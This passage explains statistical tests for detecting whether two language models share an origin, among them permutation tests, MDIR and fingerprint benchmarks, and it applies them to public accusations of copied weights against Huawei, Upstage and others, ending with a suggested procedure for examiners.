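Zhu and colleagues found a way to get valid comparisons without any training. Random initial weights are equally likely to come in any neuron order, and common training algorithms, including Adam, treat all neurons alike. Reordering the neurons before training, then training in the same way, gives the same final model with its neurons in the new order. A reordered copy of a finished model is therefore just as likely a result of training as the model itself.

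The permutation test works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity between model A and model B.
2. Reorder A's neurons at random, keeping each neuron's weights together, and measure the copy's similarity to B.
3. Repeat step 2, for example 99 times.
4. Rank the original score among the 99 others. If it is the highest, the p-value is 1/100.

If the two models are independent, A's stored order has no special connection to B, so the original score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. This makes the p-value exact for any similarity measure and any training data. A poor measure makes the test more likely to miss a related model, but does not cause extra false alarms.

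Only one of the two models has to meet the test's conditions, so a developer whose own model meets them can test someone else's model without knowing how it was trained. The conditions would fail if training used a different learning rate for each neuron position, or if the developer sorted the neurons by size afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, treats neurons differently in any single run, but Zhu and colleagues show that the p-values are still exact if every neuron has the same chance of being switched off.

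They applied the test to the distance between weights, using 99 copies with both the MLP neurons and the residual stream channels reordered. Every related pair got a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. The test works where raw distances fail because reordering doesn't change the sizes of the weights, so size cannot explain a difference between the original's score and the copies' scores.

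### A faster test

Zhu and colleagues get much smaller p-values, without making millions of copies, by matching neurons. They use linear assignment to pair the rows of U in the two models by cosine similarity, then check whether matched neurons have similar positions. If the models are independent, the matching is a random permutation.

They measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every neuron matches the one at the same position. For h neurons, it is

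r = 1 − 6S / (h(h² − 1)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences in position. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the matching puts the first three in their original places but swaps the last two. Then S = 1 + 1 = 2 and r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

A standard formula based on the t-distribution converts this correlation into a p-value of 0.019. Counting gives 0.042, because 5 of the 120 possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.9. The formula is an approximation, and for ordinary p-values it is much more accurate when a layer has thousands of neurons.

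Fisher's method then combines the layers' p-values into one. For two layers, the combined p-value is k(1 − ln k), where k is the product of their p-values. If those are 0.04 and 0.10, the product is 0.004 and the combined p-value is 0.026. It is larger than the product because many other pairs of p-values have a product that small or smaller. The method requires the layers' p-values to be independent. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds under the null hypothesis, because each MLP's neurons can be reordered without affecting the other layers.

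They also use a version of the test that matches neurons by their activations instead of their weights. Both versions depend on the order in which the neurons are stored. If someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its neurons, the matching may still find every true pair, but the paired neurons are no longer in the same positions. The p-value can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the examiner may miss the copy. A high p-value is therefore not evidence that two models are independent.

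### Compare the gate and up matches

The robust test avoids this problem by comparing two matchings of the models' neurons, one based on gate activations and the other on up activations. It computes the rank correlation between the two matchings. Shuffling a model's neurons changes both matchings in the same way, so their agreement stays the same. If the models have different numbers of neurons, the test adds rows of zeros to the smaller one.

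Zhu and colleagues ran all three tests on Llama 2 7B and several other models. They also reordered, rotated and rescaled the weights of Llama 2 7B and its fine-tune Vicuna 1.5 without changing what either model computes. The table gives each model's p-values against the original Llama 2 7B. "Tiny" means below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic stores at full precision.

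| Model | Shared origin with Llama 2 | Fast test, weights | Fast test, activations | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Llama 7B | No | 0.595 | 0.253 | 0.049 |
| AmberChat | No | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.941 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.357 | 0.703 | 0.286 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | Tiny | Tiny | Tiny |
| Altered Llama 2 7B | Yes | 0.517 | 0.323 | Tiny |
| Altered Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.688 | 0.857 | Tiny |

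The robust test identified both altered copies, which the fast tests missed. But nobody has proved its p-values correct, because two unrelated models can learn some of the same features, and this could make the pairings agree too often.

The evidence for the robust test's p-values is empirical. Across 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. That many pairs can show that a result of 0.01 is about as rare as it should be, but not that a result of 10⁻¹⁰ would occur only once in ten billion unrelated pairs. The pairs also reuse the same few base models, so they amount to far fewer than 141 independent trials. An examiner should therefore treat values from the robust test as scores whose distribution for unrelated models has been well studied, rather than as exact probabilities.

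### Results for 21 Llama-style models

The 141 unrelated pairs came from an experiment with 21 public models that have the Llama 7B architecture and a documented origin. These models form 210 pairs, and the other 69 are related. The two fast tests and the robust test each gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for every related pair.

The hardest case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama. The training after Llama 2 used about 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% as many as Llama 2's original training, and most of it went into making Code Llama. Tang and colleagues, who put the extra training at 700 billion tokens, found that HuRef's invariants gave Llemma and Llama 2 a similarity of only 0.016. The direct comparison of weights gave 0.508, just above the usual cutoff of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues' tests still detected the relationship because they combine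 thousands of weak matches in each of 32 layers. Weak matches are enough because each neuron only needs to resemble its earlier version more than it resembles the other neurons.

The two OLMo models are a stricter check for false alarms because they started from different random weights but trained on the same data. The table gives their p-values at four points in training.

| Training tokens | Fast test, weights | Fast test, activations | Robust test |
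|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

None of these results would justify an accusation. Twelve independent p-values would include at least one of 0.027 or lower by chance about 28% of the time. The robust test's values fall at every step, as one would expect if the models were gradually learning similar features. This may also be chance, since four random numbers come out in descending order one time in 24, and only a longer training run could show which explanation is right. Until then, it makes sense to require a robust-test value far below 0.01 before calling two models related.

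### Derive MDIR's bound

Zhang and Goldstein's method, MDIR, applies similar reasoning to rotations. It estimates the rotation Q̂ between two models' embeddings and finds the permutation closest to Q̂. The null hypothesis implies that Q̂ is equally likely to be any rotation.

Suppose Q̂ is a uniformly random rotation and we choose one permutation P before looking at the data. The trace t is the sum of the n entries of Q̂ that P selects, one from each row and column. Each entry has mean 0, and the squares of the entries in each row add up to 1, so each entry has variance 1/n and the sum has variance 1. For large n, the chance of a trace of at least t is roughly exp(−t²/2). The choice of P doesn't matter, because reordering a uniformly random rotation gives another uniformly random rotation.

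But MDIR chooses the best of all n! permutations after seeing Q̂. The chance that at least one of them reaches t is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a correction named after Bonferroni. This gives

p ≤ n! · exp(−t²/2).

The bound is below 1 only if t²/2 is greater than ln(n!), so the trace must exceed √(2 ln(n!)).

### Work through a width of 896

Qwen2.5 0.5B, the model in the tokenizer experiment, has a width of 896, and ln(896!) is about 5,199. The trace must therefore exceed √(2 × 5,199), or about 102.

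After 12.05 billion tokens, the trace t was 325.9, so t²/2 is about 53,105. Subtracting 5,199 leaves 47,906, so the bound is exp(−47,906), or about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

After 1.64 billion tokens, the trace was 94.5, and t²/2 was about 4,465. The bound is exp(734), which is far above 1, so it gives no evidence against the null hypothesis. Even a random rotation of this size reaches a trace of roughly 90 after the best permutation.

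The 110 channels that kept their original places at that stage are much stronger evidence, provided the examiner decided in advance to test for an unchanged order. In a random permutation, the chance that 110 or more channels keep their places is at most 1/110!, which is less than 10⁻¹⁷⁸.

The required trace grows more slowly than the width. It is 102 at a width of 896, or 11% of the maximum, and about 245 at a width of 4,096, or 6% of the maximum. Allowing for sign flips multiplies the number of possibilities by 2ⁿ and raises the required trace at a width of 896 to about 108.

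### Which steps are approximate

The correction for n! permutations is a true upper limit, but other parts of the bound are approximations.

Zhang and Goldstein prove that Q̂ is uniformly random if one model's embeddings are independent, normally distributed random numbers. This is true of newly initialized embeddings but not of trained ones. The result would carry over to trained embeddings if training treated all rotations alike, but Adam doesn't, because it adjusts each weight separately. Adam does treat all channel orders alike, so the calculation with 110 unmoved channels doesn't have this weakness.

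The formula for the chance of a large trace holds only in the limit of very large n. The normal distribution isn't enough to justify it so far from the average, so Zhang and Goldstein prove it with large deviation theory, the mathematics of very rare events. Their result gives the leading part of the exponent for traces up to half the maximum. Above that, the formula overestimates the probability. The result also leaves out an unknown constant.

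These approximations matter most near the threshold. At a width of 896, raising the trace from 102.0 to 104.2 lowers the bound from about 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so a 2% error in the expected background could make an ordinary result look certain. For the final trace of 325.9, even halving t²/2 would leave a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰⁰, so the conclusion is safe, although the exact exponent isn't meaningful.

### Compare methods on LeaFBench

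*SoK* (2025) introduced LeaFBench, a public benchmark for model fingerprints. It contains 149 models and configurations built from seven base models with 13 techniques. The base models come from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods on it. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated pair. The last column gives the share of related pairs that a method finds when its threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate. The gradient method compares how models' weights would change in response to the same inputs.

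| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 81.2% | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | 89.2% | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| Standard deviations, from Yoon and colleagues | 99.6% | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% | 1.000 | 100% |

The last column is the most useful for an examiner who wants to avoid false accusations. The gradient method is 81.2% accurate but finds barely a third of the related pairs under this stricter condition. REEF does better here than with Tang and colleagues' fixed cutoff of 0.5, probably because the benchmark selects a threshold for each method. MDIR gives the same classifications at any p-value cutoff from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵.

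LeaFBench is easier than many real cases, though. Some of its techniques, such as changing the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or letting the model look up documents, don't change the weights, so a weight comparison is between two identical sets. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which follows LeaFBench's design but tests models that also process images, separates techniques that change the weights from those that don't.

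LeaFBench also lacks pruned models, very large models, and models with added layers or disguised attention weights, so a perfect score doesn't show that a method can recognize a rotated or resized copy. It has only seven base models, so it contains few independent examples of unrelated training.

To fill some of these gaps, Zhang and Goldstein tested MDIR on 25 more models, using a significance threshold based on theory rather than on known examples. MDIR detected every documented relationship among them, including those involving pruned and upcycled models and two from RWKV, a family of non-transformer language models.

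### What a tiny p-value does not establish

A p-value is not the probability that two models are unrelated. If an examiner compared one model with all 2.9 million Hugging Face repositories and used a threshold of 0.01, unrelated models alone could produce about 29,000 matches. Multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons corrects for this. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would still be far below the threshold after the correction, but one of 0.001 would not.

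A smaller p-value does not mean that someone copied more, because its exponent also depends on the models' widths, on which channels the developers kept, and on how much the embeddings changed. MDIR gave 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama 3.2 1B and the larger Llama model it came from, and 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for an upcycled Qwen model and its parent. Both results are overwhelming evidence of a shared origin.

The tests are symmetric, so they can't identify which model came first. They also can't distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Vicuna 1.5 and Orca 2 are separate fine-tunes of Llama 2, and comparing them gives a tiny p-value even though neither developer needed the other's weights. Zhu and colleagues, and Zhang and Goldstein, list this as a limitation. The common ancestor may be a public model, an unreleased one, or a shared set of random initial weights.

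Whether anyone broke a licence depends on facts outside the weights, such as which version a developer used, what its terms allowed, and whether the developer had separate permission. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can provide evidence of possible copying but is not meant to accuse anyone directly.

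## Weigh public accusations of copied weights

Huawei in China and Upstage in South Korea were both publicly accused of using another company's weights in a model they said they had trained from scratch. Each accusation began with one similarity score that looked extremely high. A stronger test later supported the accusation against Huawei. In Upstage's case, the accuser's own company repeated the calculation with controls and found no meaningful similarity.

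### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

In July 2025, the Honest AGI Community claimed that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba. Its evidence was the standard-deviation fingerprint of Yoon and colleagues, which compares how the spread of the attention weights changes from layer to layer. The correlation between the two models was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs the group tested scored 0.7 or less.

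Huawei denied the claim. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had not continued training anyone else's model. It also said it had properly licensed and marked the open-source components in its code. The group's analysis has disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remains.

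A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it seems. Both models have 48 layers, so each curve has 48 points. If those points varied independently, unrelated models would practically never score so high. But neighboring layers tend to have similar weights, and the spread may rise or fall steadily with depth. Two unrelated models that follow the same trend will then have similar curves, as in this made-up example with five layers:

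| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |

The correlation between rows A and B is 0.97. The best straight line through either row is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2) for A and (−0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.4, 0.2) for B. The correlation between these remainders is exactly zero, so the trend explains all of the similarity. Yoon and colleagues standardized their curves but did not remove a trend. Averaging four types of matrix doesn't remove it either, because the same trend can affect all four.

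Other unrelated models can also score high on this fingerprint. Chen and colleagues applied it to 27 pairs of models with independent origins, and at least five pairs scored above 0.927. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored 0.952, and Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B scored 0.956. Chen and colleagues say they normalized some of their scores to between 0 and 1. If they converted these from the usual range of −1 to 1, a score of 0.956 means a correlation of about 0.91, which is still close to Pangu's. The fingerprint was a good reason to investigate further, but it could not justify an accusation.

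Stronger evidence came a month later from MDIR, which looks for a permutation linking two models' embeddings. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025), the first paper on the method, compared Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen2.5-14B using the 101,486 tokens their vocabularies share. The trace was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, while by the method's formula chance could plausibly produce a trace of up to about 278 at this width. The p-value was 10⁻³²²²³⁷³. The attention matrices and the shared experts also matched.

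The trace for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 75% of the maximum. The published p-value implies about 71% for Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Zhang lists as a case of heavy continued pretraining. Pangu therefore resembles Qwen2.5-14B about as closely as a known descendant resembles its parent.

A trend with depth can't explain this result, because the trace depends on individual channels, not on the average weight size in each layer. Similar training data is also unlikely to explain it, since Zhang's small control models gave no significant match when started from different random seeds. If the measurement is correct, the two models very probably share an origin.

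Zhang goes further and concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, partly because Huawei released its model about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. The later paper by Zhang and Goldstein, however, lists Pangu's origin as unclear. The result is worth repeating independently, which should be easy because both models' weights are public and, according to Zhang, the method takes less than an hour on an ordinary PC.

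Zhang calls the case "comprehensive obfuscation" and describes the matrices that relate the two models as close to permutations. Ordinary training leaves channels in place, so if they really are in a different order, someone must have moved them, though that would not show why.

Yoon and colleagues also accuse Huawei of fabricating parts of its technical report and suggest that the model's main contributors probably knew. A weight comparison provides no evidence about what individuals knew. Qwen2.5-14B's licence, Apache 2.0, allows others to build on the model if they keep the required notices, so the main questions are whether Huawei gave proper credit and whether its account of the training was true.

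### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Solar Open 100B was Upstage's entry in a South Korean government program to develop domestic AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, models in the program must start from random weights and have a complete, traceable training history.

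Ko's evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalization gains. KoreaTechDesk reports it as 0.968, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives the original figure as 0.99. When the company repeated the calculation, scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across the layers and averaged 0.95, so the two published figures may describe different layers or averages. The difference doesn't matter much, because unrelated models can easily reach either value.

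Gains usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so any two gain vectors point in roughly the same direction. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their dot product is 4.00 and each has squared length 4.04, so their cosine similarity is 0.99. Subtracting the means leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which have a dot product of zero, so the deviations from the mean are uncorrelated.

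For two long, independent vectors with mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine similarity is about

m² / (m² + s²).

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 1/1.01, or 0.99. A standard deviation of 0.18 gives 0.968, the other reported figure. Centering, which means subtracting each vector's mean first, brings the expected value to zero. At a width of 4,096, chance typically moves the centered score by about 0.016, so a real match would be easy to see.

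Upstage replied the next day with a public session at its Seoul office, attended by about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that the company disclosed training logs and checkpoints, called the similarity a statistical illusion, and asked for an apology. Upstage also said that the two tokenizers shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary of 196,000.

Upstage was right that cosine similarity is a poor measure for gains. It also said that the gains make up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that the other 99.9996% is completely different from other models. The first figure fits two gain vectors in each of 48 layers, or 393,216 weights out of 100 billion. But comparing the gains doesn't show whether the rest of the weights differ, so the second claim does not follow from the first. The tokenizer argument is also weak, because someone can replace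 a model's tokenizer and keep its layers.

The training records are better evidence. KoreaTechDesk reports that the loss started high and fell gradually, as it should in a model trained from scratch. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens its loss starts near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A copied model with new random embeddings could start almost as high, though its loss would probably fall much faster. Early checkpoints are stronger evidence than the loss curve because a reviewer can compare their weights directly with those of GLM-4.5-Air.

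Sionic AI then published a revised analysis with the controls that the original claim had lacked. The controls were INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model with the same width.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open 100B | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
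| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open 100B and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Without centering, the unrelated model scored at least as high as the disputed pair. After centering, only the known fine-tune stood out. The company also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case layers had been copied to different positions. The centered score averaged 0.013 for layers at the same position and 0.011 for layers at different positions, so the comparison showed no correspondence between layers.

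The revised analysis removes the evidence for copying, but a low centered score doesn't prove that two models are independent. Reordering the residual stream's channels would bring the score of a true copy close to zero. Gain folding can make unrelated models look like copies, because the gains of any two folded models have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. An examiner should therefore not use the gains as a fingerprint.

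Sionic AI concluded that the gains alone can't settle the question, and recommended testing the models with HuRef and REEF. HuRef is the better choice, because REEF also gives high scores to many unrelated models. The 80,000 shared tokens would also be enough for MDIR's embedding test. The published evidence gives no good reason to believe that Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, and Upstage's records support its account.

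### Miqu-70B and Llama3-V

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a quantized model called Miqu-70B to Hugging Face, and people soon suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it, and said it was an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues found in tests that Miqu-70B and Llama 2 70B are related, which is consistent with Mensch's account. But the weights alone could not have identified Mistral as the developer, because anyone can download Llama 2 and train it further.

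The main evidence against Llama3-V, a model for text and images released in 2024, was its behavior. That June, a GitHub post accused its developers of taking work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model of the same kind. According to Zhang, the test used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions and their modern equivalents. Llama3-V could read them, although few models would have learned to do so. Its developers withdrew the model, and two of them apologized.

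A simple weight comparison would have been misleading here. Both models used Llama 3 as their language model, so those weights would have matched even if nobody had copied anything from MiniCPM. The examiner can instead subtract the original Llama 3 weights from both models and compare what remains. If Llama3-V contains many of the same small changes that MiniCPM's developers made to Llama 3, the two models probably share more than their base model. Separate fine-tuning can also produce similar changes, so the examiner needs other fine-tunes of Llama 3 as controls. The examiner can also compare the parts of the models that process images, if they don't come from the same public source.

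### Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B

An outsider can compare models using only their answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked many models trivial questions with one-word answers, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models differ in the answers they give most often, so the distribution of a model's replies works as a fingerprint. Bruckner could not distinguish the answers of one company's flagship model from those of an open-weight Qwen model.

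*Forty Questions* (2026) examined a similar match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Qwen3 235B. Across 96 questions, each was the other's closest match. Palmyra X5 was closer to Qwen3 235B than to the next candidate by 2.3 nats per question, or a factor of about ten in probability. Bruckner had found that the two models' answers differed no more than two halves of a single model's answers typically do. These fingerprints are fairly stable. When *Forty Questions* retested fourteen models weeks or months later, their most common answers were the same for 89% of the questions.

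Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, although it names GLM-5.2 as the base of the next version, Palmyra x6. *Forty Questions* concludes that the two models answer alike, not that one derives from the other. Distillation could produce similar answers without shared weights. Writer's service also charged for 243 input tokens for a one-line question, which suggests hidden instructions that may have affected the results. The match is a good reason to ask Writer about Palmyra X5's origin, and comparing the weights could answer the question directly.

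### A fair procedure

These cases suggest how an examiner should handle a suspicion before making it public:

1. **State the claim narrowly.** "These models share an origin" is a claim that weights can test. "This company stole the model" is not.
2. **Choose the method in advance.** The examiner should fix the layers, tokens and threshold before seeing any scores, and record every possible parent tested, to correct for the number of comparisons.
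3. **Run related and unrelated controls.** The unrelated models should resemble the suspect in depth, width and design. For Pangu, that means other models with about 48 layers. For Solar, a single unrelated model was enough to reveal the mistake.
4. **Use features that fail for different reasons.** The standard deviations of the query and key matrices can both follow the same trend with depth, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. An embedding match and an agreement between gate and up neurons are much less likely to share an error.
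5. **Align the models before ruling out a connection.** A low score may only mean that someone reordered or rotated the weights. The examiner should also check whether both models descend from the same public base.
6. **Ask the developer for records and a reply before publishing.** The developer should receive the scores, the code and the exact versions of the files, with enough time to check them. If the training records are confidential, a neutral reviewer can examine them privately.
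7. **Have someone else repeat the test.** A second team should be able to start from the public files and get the same result. If it can't, the examiner should correct the claim as visibly as the original.

Early checkpoints are the most useful records a developer can provide. If a model derives from the suspected parent, its first checkpoint should be closer to the parent than its final version, because training has had less time to change the weights. If the model started from its own random weights, its similarity to the suspected parent should stay near the level seen between unrelated models throughout training.

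A developer who kept the random seed and the original code can provide even better evidence by regenerating the initial weights. Input embeddings can stay close to their initial values for thousands of training steps, as they did in one OLMo run that Lopardo and colleagues studied. A clear match between a model and its claimed random start would be very hard to fake. For a matrix with hundreds of millions of entries, a random start from any other seed would have almost no similarity to the model's weights, and trying millions of seeds would barely raise the best score.
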